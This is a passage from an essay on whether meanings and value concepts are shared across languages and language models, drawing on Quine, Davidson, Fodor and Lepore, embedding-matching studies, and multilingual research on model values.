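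An algorithm that finds one best match between two vocabularies may seem to refute this. In the earlier example with "dog" and "milk", only one pairing preserved all the distances. The square of seasons had several equally good pairings, but real vocabularies are probably too irregular for exact ties, so a good match does exclude many translation manuals, such as one that translates "gavagai" as "Tuesday".

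But the algorithm pairs words with other words. If it matches "gavagai" with "rabbit", the two words have similar roles in their languages. If "rabbit" referred to rabbit stages, and "is the same as" had the adjusted meaning in the table, English speakers would still write exactly the same sentences, so every embedding and every match would stay the same. The match therefore leaves the reference of "gavagai" as open as that of "rabbit". Quine accepted this consequence. The problem also arises between two English speakers, who overlook it because each translates the other's "rabbit" as "rabbit".

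The match is also best only under the rule that distances should agree. Quine knew that linguists rely on such rules, such as the assumption that a short word is more likely to stand for a whole animal than for a part of one. He considered this sensible but did not regard the rules as laws about speakers.

I think most scientists would say the best reply to Quine is that the preference for whole animals could be such a law. If people expect a rabbit that runs behind a bush to come out as the same rabbit, and this expectation helps children learn the word, then translating the word as "rabbit" explains more than translating it as "rabbit stage". Quine could redescribe the expectation in terms of stages, but the description would be more complicated and explain nothing extra. Scientists often choose between theories on such grounds. Quine's answer was that translation is worse off than physics,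 because the evidence leaves nothing for a translation manual to be right or wrong about. That is hard to accept if a manual also has to fit what psychologists know about perception and learning. However, this reply depends on watching how people deal with rabbits, which no amount of text can replace.

Quine's linguist and a text-matching algorithm have opposite strengths. The linguist does best with words such as "red" and "rabbit", because speakers who see the same thing agree on whether the word applies. "Bachelor" is much harder, because whether someone says it on seeing a man's face depends on whom they know, and speakers share its meaning mainly through its links to words such as "unmarried". An algorithm has plenty of evidence about those links but none about what people were looking at when they said "rabbit". This may partly explain why Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan found better matches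 for numbers and kinship than for natural things.

### Could there be a language that nobody can translate?

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, drew a different lesson from the imagined linguist. A conceptual scheme is supposed to be a system of categories that gives form to experience. Some thinkers, such as the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, believed that speakers of distant languages could have schemes too different to compare. Davidson argued that nobody can make sense of this idea:

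1. People who can translate each other's languages share a scheme, so a radically different scheme would need a language that we cannot translate.
2. To treat sounds as speech, we have to suppose that the speakers have beliefs and intend to express them.
3. We can't find out what the speakers believe without understanding their words, and we can't understand their words without knowing a good deal about what they believe.
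4. The only way to begin is to assume that they are right about most things, as we see them. Philosophers call this assumption charity.
5. Any interpretation that succeeds will therefore show widespread agreement, so we could never be in a position to judge that the speakers' concepts are radically different from ours.

In Davidson's example of charity, a ketch sails past and a friend admires the "handsome yawl", which is a different kind of sailing boat. If the friend has good eyesight and a clear view, it is more plausible that they use "yawl" in an unusual way than that they have misjudged the position of the mast.

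Davidson does accept smaller failures of translation, because they can be understood against a background of successful translation. In the search for Korean emotion words without an English equivalent, for example, a word stood out as a gap because most other words had a close match. The expressions that Hsieh and Lian call unalignable are also local failures of this kind.

The findings about models mostly presuppose Davidson's conclusion, so they provide little support for it. Zhou and colleagues used translated sentences to fit and test their rotations, and Conneau and colleagues needed a dictionary to score their map. Neither experiment could have included a language that nobody could translate. A failed match would not reveal such a language either, because the same method also failed to match English embeddings made by different algorithms.

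A program that matches two languages without a dictionary makes no assumption about what their speakers believe. It assumes only that the two spaces have similar shapes, which is a kind of charity about structure, and this assumption can turn out to be wrong. When it leads to correct translations that nobody supplied, the agreement between the spaces is a discovery and not just a condition of the method.

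One objection to Davidson is that we might recognise a language without being able to translate any of it. Suppose archaeologists found a huge library in an unknown script, and a model trained on it learned to predict the next sign about as well as other models predict Spanish, but nobody could match its embeddings to those of any known language. Many people would conclude that the signs were probably writing. Davidson could reply that birdsong is also partly predictable, and that only an interpretation can show that the signs mean anything. I think the library would still be fairly good evidence that they do, especially if it had desks and lamps for reading, but it would not show that the people who wrote the texts had concepts alien to ours.

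*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a language model may use a distinction for which humans have no adequate concept. Researchers could find the internal state, activate it and measure its effects on the model's behaviour without being able to say what it represents. It is not yet known whether trained models contain such states. Even if they do, the same models also answer ordinary questions in English, so this would be a local failure of translation, which Davidson allows. Pierucci and colleagues also point out that two models could converge on the same distinction even if humans don't understand it.

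Davidson's argument is also a problem for people who believe in one universal scheme. He wrote that if we can't make sense of saying that schemes differ, we can't make sense of saying that they are one. He also rejected the picture of a single space in which every scheme has a position, which is close to how many researchers now describe multilingual models. They can answer that their claim is more modest, because a similarity score well above the score for shuffled sentences has a definite meaning and allows for differences of degree.

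It is less clear that they can separate differences in concepts from differences in belief. According to Davidson, no general principle or evidence can force us to choose between the two. Indonesians may have a concept, "malu", that English speakers lack, or both groups may have a concept of embarrassment in front of elders and disagree about whether such embarrassment is worth cultivating. If Davidson is right, the proposed test with descriptions of Korean emotions could measure how far two groups differ, but the line between a lexical and a conceptual gap would remain partly a matter of choice.

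### Positions in different spaces

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that concepts are positions in a space of neural activity, and that two concepts are similar if their positions are close. For example, faces can be arranged in a space with an axis for each feature that matters to perception, such as the width of the nose. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore asked in 1992 how anyone could compare the spaces of two people. Brains have different numbers of neurons with different connections, so their axes don't correspond. If we first have to know which axes mean the same thing, we need the notion of sameness of meaning that the theory was supposed to replace.

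*How Can I Know What You Think?* (Laakso and Cottrell, 1998) proposed comparing the distances between examples instead of the networks' axes. For m examples, one calculates the m(m − 1)/2 pairwise distances in each network, then correlates the two lists. This works even if the networks have different numbers of neurons. CKA follows the same idea. *Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) made the idea known in neuroscience, where it addressed the problem that a model's units don't correspond to a brain scanner's measurements.

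To test the method, Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They gave the networks different kinds of input, comparing them to species with different senses. Some networks received the strength of the light at 12 wavelengths as decimals, others received the same measurements in binary digits or as patterns of activity over several units, and the rest received only the sample's serial number. The serial numbers had almost no correlation with the other inputs. After training, correlations were above 0.87 between networks with the same kind of input and above 0.8 between networks with different encodings of the measurements. Networks trained on serial numbers were somewhat less similar to the others.

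In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of neurons in the middle layer from one to ten. The networks with one or two failed to learn the task. Among the others, the average correlation was 0.93 between networks with the same kind of input, but only about 0.3 between a network trained on measurements and one trained on serial numbers. Laakso and Cottrell thought shorter training was the likely reason.

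This answers how to compare two spaces, but the agreement is less surprising than it looks. All the networks learned the same five labels, so each had to group the reds together and separate them from the greens. The serial numbers followed the order of the colours in the database, so they gave some information about the correct label. The researchers also knew which points in two networks came from the same sample.

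Research on languages has used less of this help. Nobody gave the English and German models common labels, and Conneau and colleagues didn't tell their program which points belonged together. Their result is therefore a better answer to the 1992 challenge than the colour networks were. It shows that two spaces with unrelated axes can share enough structure for a program to find most of the corresponding words.

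Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, were not persuaded by the colour networks. Part of their reply concerns concepts that agree on some dimensions but not on others. Two people may place rocks at the same point for hardness, colour and weight, while one also thinks rocks are animate. Fodor and Lepore doubt that the two have similar concepts of a rock, even though one space fits inside the other.

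That is a good objection to comparing only the dimensions that two spaces share, but comparing all the distances deals with it quite well. Suppose that rocks, bricks and turtles have hardness 9, 8 and 5. One person's space has no other dimension. The other person's space adds animacy, with rocks and turtles at 4 and bricks at 0:

| distance between | hardness only | hardness and animacy |
|---|---|---|
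| rock and brick | 1 | 4.1 |
| rock and turtle | 4 | 4 |
| brick and turtle | 3 | 5 |

For the person who thinks rocks are animate, a rock is slightly closer to a turtle than to a brick. The correlation between the two columns is only 0.08, so the method would show a large difference.

Fodor and Lepore's argument that similar meanings can't substitute for identical ones is harder to answer. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is true only in the second case. The Hindi words "tau" (father's older brother) and "chacha" (father's younger brother) are also similar in meaning, but no man can be both to the same person. A model can represent the two words slightly differently and use that difference, so the objection doesn't rule out spaces as a theory of meaning. But it does limit what a high similarity score can show, because two languages can match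 very well on average and still differ in ways that change whether a sentence is true.

Their most basic complaint is that Churchland confused a space of neural activity, where each axis is the activity of a neuron, with a space of meanings, where each axis is a property such as hardness. Even a perfect method for comparing brain states would not show that similar states have similar content. If an axis stands for redness because red things cause activity along it, they ask why the concept of a dog shouldn't get its content from dogs in the same way, without depending on neighbouring concepts. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that, in practice, comparing distances has led researchers to wrong conclusions about whether brains and neural networks work by the same mechanism.

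### What is it that has the structure?

The mathematician Max Newman raised a more general form of this problem in 1928, in reply to Bertrand Russell, who held that we know only the structure of the physical world and not what has that structure. Newman pointed out that any collection of things can have any structure, provided there are enough of them.

Take red, orange and yellow. Orange is similar to both of the others, while red and yellow are less similar to each other. Now pair red with a coin, orange with a key and yellow with a pen, and call two of these objects "akin" if the colours paired with them are similar. The key is akin to the coin and to the pen, but the coin and the pen are not akin. The three objects now have the structure of the three colours. In general, if R is a relation among some things and f pairs each of them with a new object, one can define

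S(f(a), f(b)) holds exactly when R(a, b) holds

and S will have the same structure as R. So the statement that some relation among the objects has this structure says only how many objects there are.

The usual reply is that not every relation counts. Someone made up "akin" just to fit the colours, whereas researchers in matching studies choose a measure such as the cosine in advance and apply it to both spaces. The spaces could have failed to match, and similarity did fall sharply when researchers shuffled the translations. Newman's objection therefore doesn't make the agreement between two language models trivial.

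The problem returns when we ask what the models' structure represents. A model trained only on text arranges colour words in a certain way, and we can say that this arrangement represents colours because we can compare it with how similar the colours look. The model has access to those similarities only through what people have written.

Kawakita and colleagues studied this relation directly in *Is my "red" your "red"?* (2025). They asked people to judge the similarity of 93 colours, and then matched the judgements of different groups without telling the program which colour was which. Let Dᵢⱼ be the difference that one group sees between colours i and j, and D′ₖₗ the difference that another group sees between k and l. The program looks for a table of weights T that makes the following sum as small as possible:

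Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Tᵢₖ Tⱼₗ

Tᵢₖ is large if the program pairs colour i in one group with colour k in the other. As in the toy example with "dog" and "chien", a good pairing gives similar distances in both groups. The program correctly matched groups of people with typical colour vision, pairing red with red rather than green. It could not match the judgements of colour-blind people to those of people with typical vision.

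This is strong evidence that people with typical vision have the same relations among colours, and the colour-blind group shows that the method doesn't match everyone. But it doesn't show that red looks the same to two people. If all of one person's colour experiences differed from another's but had the same relations to one another, both people would make the same judgements and the method would still match them. Laakso and Cottrell set this question aside at the start of their paper, conceding that we may be unable to compare experiences.

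### Perception, use and contact with the world

Adding a causal link, so that a state means "dog" because dogs produce it, may not be enough to settle what the state means. Landau and Keren recall Fodor's objection that a horse in poor light may produce the same state. If the state means whatever produces it, it means "dog or badly lit horse", and mistaking the horse for a dog is not an error. Two models might share such a confusion, and even perfect agreement between them would not reveal it.

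Many philosophers answer that meaning also depends on function. A state means "dog" if its function is to help an animal or a machine deal with dogs, even if horses sometimes trigger it. In some versions, the function must come from evolution, which would exclude language models. It would also exclude Swampman, the exact copy of a person that lightning creates by chance in Davidson's thought experiment. The philosopher Nicholas Shea also allows functions to come from learning and feedback, so Swampman's states could acquire meaning over time, and perhaps a model's could too.

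If function matters, some experiments on language models provide evidence beyond geometric similarity. When Zhou and colleagues moved the English model's state for a country into the German model, the correct capital often became more probable. The German model could use the state for the same purpose as the English one, though that purpose was only to continue a sentence. This is better evidence of a common concept than a similarity score.

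How much a structural match leaves out depends on the concept. Concepts like "seven" and "bachelor" consist mostly of relations to other concepts, so two languages with the same relations come close to sharing the concept. Having the concept "milk" also includes being able to recognise milk. A model can learn from text to produce statements that milk goes sour and comes from cows, and a match can show that "milk" and "lait" have the same role in such statements. But someone has to look at the white liquid in a particular glass to find out whether both words apply to it.

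People don't have this kind of contact with everything they talk about either. Most of us have never detected a neutrino and rely on physicists who have. A model trained only on text relies on other people in the same way, but even for milk, rabbits and the colour red. Philosophers disagree about whether relying on other people's contact to this extent is enough to have a concept, and finding the same structure in more languages will not settle the question.

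## Are value concepts shared across languages in the same way?

Concepts such as fairness, harm and respect are harder to check against the world than concepts such as milk or rabbits. Some AI safety researchers nonetheless hope that models can learn human values largely from text. This would require a model to recover these concepts from what people write. The concepts must also be much the same for speakers of different languages, unless somebody decides whose idea of fairness the model should learn.

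### The natural abstraction hypothesis

One reason for optimism is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI safety researcher John Wentworth set out in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*. It holds that different minds in the same world tend to settle on the same useful concepts.

The argument starts from the fact that only some information about a system matters far away from it. A turning gear's speed of rotation affects distant things, but almost none of the individual movements of its atoms do. Chan, Lang and Jenner explain in *Natural Abstractions* that this speed is also redundant, meaning that it can be worked out from many separate parts of the gear. It equals the speed of any patch of the gear divided by that patch's distance from the axle. A patch 2 cm out that moves at 10 cm per second gives 5 radians per second, and so does a patch 4 cm out that moves at 20 cm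 per second. Anyone who wants to predict what the machine will do therefore has a reason to track the rotation and ignore the atoms.

Wentworth also expects such concepts to be roughly discrete. There is a concept of a tree, but no continuous range of concepts that differ from it by tiny amounts. People on an equatorial island may have no concept of snow, but any two people who have one should have the same one. A mind's values affect which concepts it picks, but not which concepts are available.

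Wentworth's evidence is that people can learn a word from a few examples, which would be impossible if the word could have any of an enormous number of slightly different meanings. Chan and colleagues add that some neural networks have developed human concepts of trees and of chess. Neither argument relies on translation between human languages. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) discusses translation only in the sense of expressing one agent's concepts in terms of another's. It assumes that both agents make the same predictions about the same environment, which no one can assume about two communities of speakers. In the comments on Wentworth's post, one reader cited differences between languages as evidence against the hypothesis, and another suggested comparing human and machine concepts the way researchers had matched English and Mandarin.

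A third reader raised the main objection, that the hypothesis is more plausible for trees than for justice. Different minds will arrive at the same concept only if it depends mostly on the thing itself, but ideas of justice also depend on human instincts and cultural history. Wentworth agrees that a concept can become natural because influential agents use it. If judges, employers and neighbours all act on a norm of fairness, anyone who wants to predict them needs that concept. But this makes the concept natural only where people follow the norm, and a model trained on text from a community with a different norm would learn a different concept. Chan and colleagues say it would be especially fortunate if human values were themselves natural abstractions.

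### Directions for values inside a model

In *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) looked for seven value concepts in 16 languages: commonsense morality, deontology (judging acts by duties), utilitarianism (judging them by their effect on well-being), fairness, truthfulness, toxicity and harmfulness. For each concept they used pairs of texts, such as a request for a tutorial on making breakfast and one on making a bomb. The direction for the concept is the average difference between a model's internal states for the two texts, as with the earlier steering vectors. They counted the concept as recognised in a new pair if the dot product of this direction and the difference between that pair's internal states was positive, which would happen half the time by chance.

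Suppose the English direction is (3, 0). A French pair with a difference of (2, 1) gives a dot product of 6, so the English direction sorts it correctly, and the cosine between the two is 0.89. A pair with a difference of (1, 5) gives a dot product of 3, so it is also sorted correctly, but the cosine is only 0.20. One language's direction can therefore sort pairs correctly in another language even when the two languages' directions differ widely.

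The models recognised value concepts well. Even the smallest, with 560 million parameters, scored at least 65 per cent in every language in its training text, including Chichewa, which made up 0.00007 per cent of that text. A larger model in the same family scored above 81 per cent in ten of its 12 languages. The mix of languages in training affected how similar the directions were and how well they transferred. Here a direction transfers if it works in another language at least as well as that language's own direction.

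| | training text | directions least like the others | transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | about 90% English | English | mostly from English to other languages |
| Qwen, 7B | mainly Chinese and English | Chinese and English | mostly from Chinese and English to other languages |
| BLOOMZ, 7B | more balanced, 30% English | Tamil, Telugu, Swahili and Chichewa | both ways, except for languages with very little text |

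In Llama 2, the English direction differed from those of other languages but worked well in them, while their directions worked less well in English. As with the steering vectors, English may give the least noisy estimate, and the direction estimated from a language the model handles poorly is easy to outperform. Xu, Dong and colleagues report that differences in performance between languages don't fully explain this asymmetry.

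Related languages also had more similar directions, but only after adjusting for how much text each language had. In the largest Llama 2 model, this adjustment raised the correlation between family relationship and similarity of directions from −0.07 to 0.78.

We can learn little from these results about the values of the people who speak the languages. The researchers took all the texts from English datasets and produced the other 15 versions with Google Translate, keeping the English answers. A model could get full marks in Telugu by applying an English speaker's judgement of fairness to Telugu sentences. The experiment therefore shows that models connect one set of value concepts to many languages, but not whether Telugu speakers would make the same judgements. Xu, Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they set cultural differences aside. *MET* (2026) criticises other multilingual tests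 of moral judgement for the same reliance on direct translation. It found that the moral considerations that help a model most differ systematically between cultures.

### From good and bad to the rule of law

The simplest evaluation, whether something is good or bad, seems to be the most widely shared. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compared directions for positive and negative sentiment in three models. The cosine between a multilingual direction and the direction for a single language was above 0.98 in most cases, and the lowest was 0.94, for Javanese. The multilingual direction probably draws on the same languages, which would raise these figures. But even the average of five directions at right angles to one another would have a cosine of only 0.45 with each. The result fits the finding that pleasantness is the most consistent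 basis for grouping emotions across language families.

More specific values are a harder test. In *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) started from Chinese instead of English. They used the 12 values that the Chinese government promotes as core socialist values, including harmony, patriotism and the rule of law. A language model wrote dilemmas in Chinese on topics from the *People's Daily*, each with one option that upholds a value and one that sacrifices it. Two students removed poor examples. The researchers then had the remaining 14,400 translated into five languages and had people who knew those languages check the translations.

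The table shows how strongly four models agreed with the options that uphold the value, apparently as a percentage of the maximum.

| | Chinese | English | Japanese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 89.0 | 93.7 | 90.2 | 89.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.0 | 89.0 | 91.8 | 87.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.5 | 88.5 | 87.0 | 81.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.6 | 88.1 | 79.6 | 91.4 |

Agreement with Chinese values was not noticeably higher in Chinese than in English for any model, which suggests that using a language does not by itself lead a model to express the values of that language's speakers. In Mistral, which was trained mainly on English, agreement was 24 points lower in Chinese. Poor command of Chinese is a more likely explanation for that gap than a difference in values concerning harmony or patriotism.

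Xu, Xu and colleagues also computed directions from the Chinese texts and added them to the models' states. This raised agreement in all five other languages, which they take as a sign that the representations are partly shared. It is less clear what the directions represent, because the option that sacrifices the value always favours short-term or personal gain. A direction labelled "rule of law" could therefore partly represent unselfishness in general.

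### The same dilemma in English and Chinese

Even with a shared direction, a model may reach different verdicts in different languages. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) tested 13 models on 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection. In one case, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. One model condemned the parents in English and sided with them in Chinese.

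Such a difference could come from how a model reads the story or from how it reasons about it. Li and colleagues therefore varied the language of the story and the language of the reasoning separately, for example by presenting an English story and asking for reasoning in Chinese. Nine models completed all four combinations.

| | Reddit dilemmas | Chinese dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| people who found the narrator in the wrong | 53.6% | 50.0% |
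| the same verdict from the average model | 39.6% | 29.7% |
| average shift when the story's language changes | 3.5 points | 3.3 points |
| average shift when the reasoning language changes | 7.2 points | 6.9 points |

Most models were more lenient when both the story and the reasoning were in Chinese. To see whether their priorities had changed, Li and colleagues fitted the formula

log [P / (1 − P)] = β₀ + Σ β_d m_d

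where P is the probability of a harsh verdict, m_d is how strongly a story involves a consideration such as harm, equality or loyalty, and β_d is how much that consideration affects the verdict. β₀ is general severity. If the other terms add up to zero, lowering β₀ from 0 to −0.4 reduces the probability of a harsh verdict from 50 to 40 per cent without changing any priority.

The ranking of the considerations was similar in all the language conditions, with an average correlation of 0.88. Li and colleagues conclude that the models change how harshly they judge while their values stay the same, which is probably right on average but too simple. With seven considerations, a correlation of 0.88 is about what results from swapping three pairs of neighbours in the ranking. A uniform change in severity should also move verdicts in only one direction. Changing the reasoning language reversed 19.3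 per cent of verdicts, but the net shift was only about 7 points, so roughly a third of the reversals must have gone against the trend. Some of these may be close calls that any small change would reverse. But Li and colleagues themselves write in their conclusion that the reasoning language can bring in a different moral framework for the same facts.

The models' Chinese reasoning was about a quarter as long as their English reasoning, so some of the leniency may come from less deliberation. Bilingual people also judge some dilemmas differently in a foreign language, but that is little reason to think they have two concepts of harm.

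### The values Claude expresses

These experiments used artificial questions, whereas Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, examined 309,815 real conversations in which users had asked for something subjective, such as advice. The sample included roughly 5,000 conversations for each combination of three Claude models and 20 languages. Claude labelled each of 339 values as present or absent in its side of each conversation. The researchers then looked for values that tend to occur together and found four main axes: deference versus caution, warmth versus rigour, depth versus brevity, and candour versus execution (getting the task done).

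Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigour in English and Russian. It was most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. It leaned furthest towards candour in Dutch and towards execution in Indonesian. But the four axes capture only 15 per cent of the variation between conversations.

The differences between models give an idea of scale. Opus 4.7 averaged 0.24 standard deviations towards caution, and Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.14 towards deference. If conversations follow a bell curve, a random Opus conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet one only about 61 per cent of the time. Anthropic calls these differences small compared with the variation between conversations.

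Several things could make Claude's answers differ between languages:

- **Topic.** Hindi speakers may ask about different things than Russian speakers do. Anthropic adjusted for the task and topic of each conversation, but two requests for career advice can still be quite different.
- **What users want.** Anthropic also adjusted for the values that users expressed. This can't account for someone who hopes for reassurance without showing it.
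- **Tone.** In Hindi and Arabic, Claude's answers had more polite language, humour and praise. Much of this is manner, and a language with more elaborate forms of politeness may simply make an answer look warmer.
- **The concept.** Claude might count different acts as honest or respectful in different languages. The study did not test this.

In Anthropic's example, two people submit the same business plan for feedback, one in Hindi and one in Russian. If both answers mention the same flaw but the Hindi one puts it more gently, the difference is in tone. If the Hindi answer leaves the flaw out, Claude has been less candid in Hindi, even if it would define candour the same way in both languages. Anthropic doesn't know which properties of the training data cause the differences, or how much of the variation users would want.

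### Having a value concept and acting on it

A model might represent honesty identically in 20 languages and still answer more frankly in some than in others, just as a habitual liar can know what honesty is. Anthropic's earlier study, *Values in the Wild* (2025), defines a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a response, and makes no claim about what is inside the model. Xu, Dong and colleagues instead measured how models represent concepts such as fairness, and a model can distinguish fair statements from unfair ones without treating anyone fairly.

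A model's answers to the same dilemma can conflict depending on how the question is asked. Qwen3-8B's agreement with the options that uphold Chinese values was about 90 per cent, but when it had to choose between the two options, its probability of choosing them was only about 62 per cent. The second figure was nearly the same in Chinese, English, Japanese and Russian, so the gap between endorsing a value and choosing it was much larger than any difference between the languages. "Malu" showed a similar gap between defining a concept and applying it.

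A model's behaving differently in two languages is only weak evidence that its concepts differ. The same value could even lead to different behavior, if a remark that sounds frank to a Russian speaker would be an insult in Hindi. Similar behavior doesn't prove that a concept is shared either, because developers can train a model to be polite in every language.

A better test would translate the same conversation into several languages and ask a model each time whether the answer in it was honest or respectful, so that only the language of the judgement varied. Anthropic did something close to this to check its labels, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. It translated 800 conversations into eight languages and could not rule out that the labels still depended on the language. If they do, some of the reported differences in Claude's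 values could come from the labelling. Testing whether speakers of different languages share the concepts would require native speakers to judge the same conversations, including some originally written in their own language.
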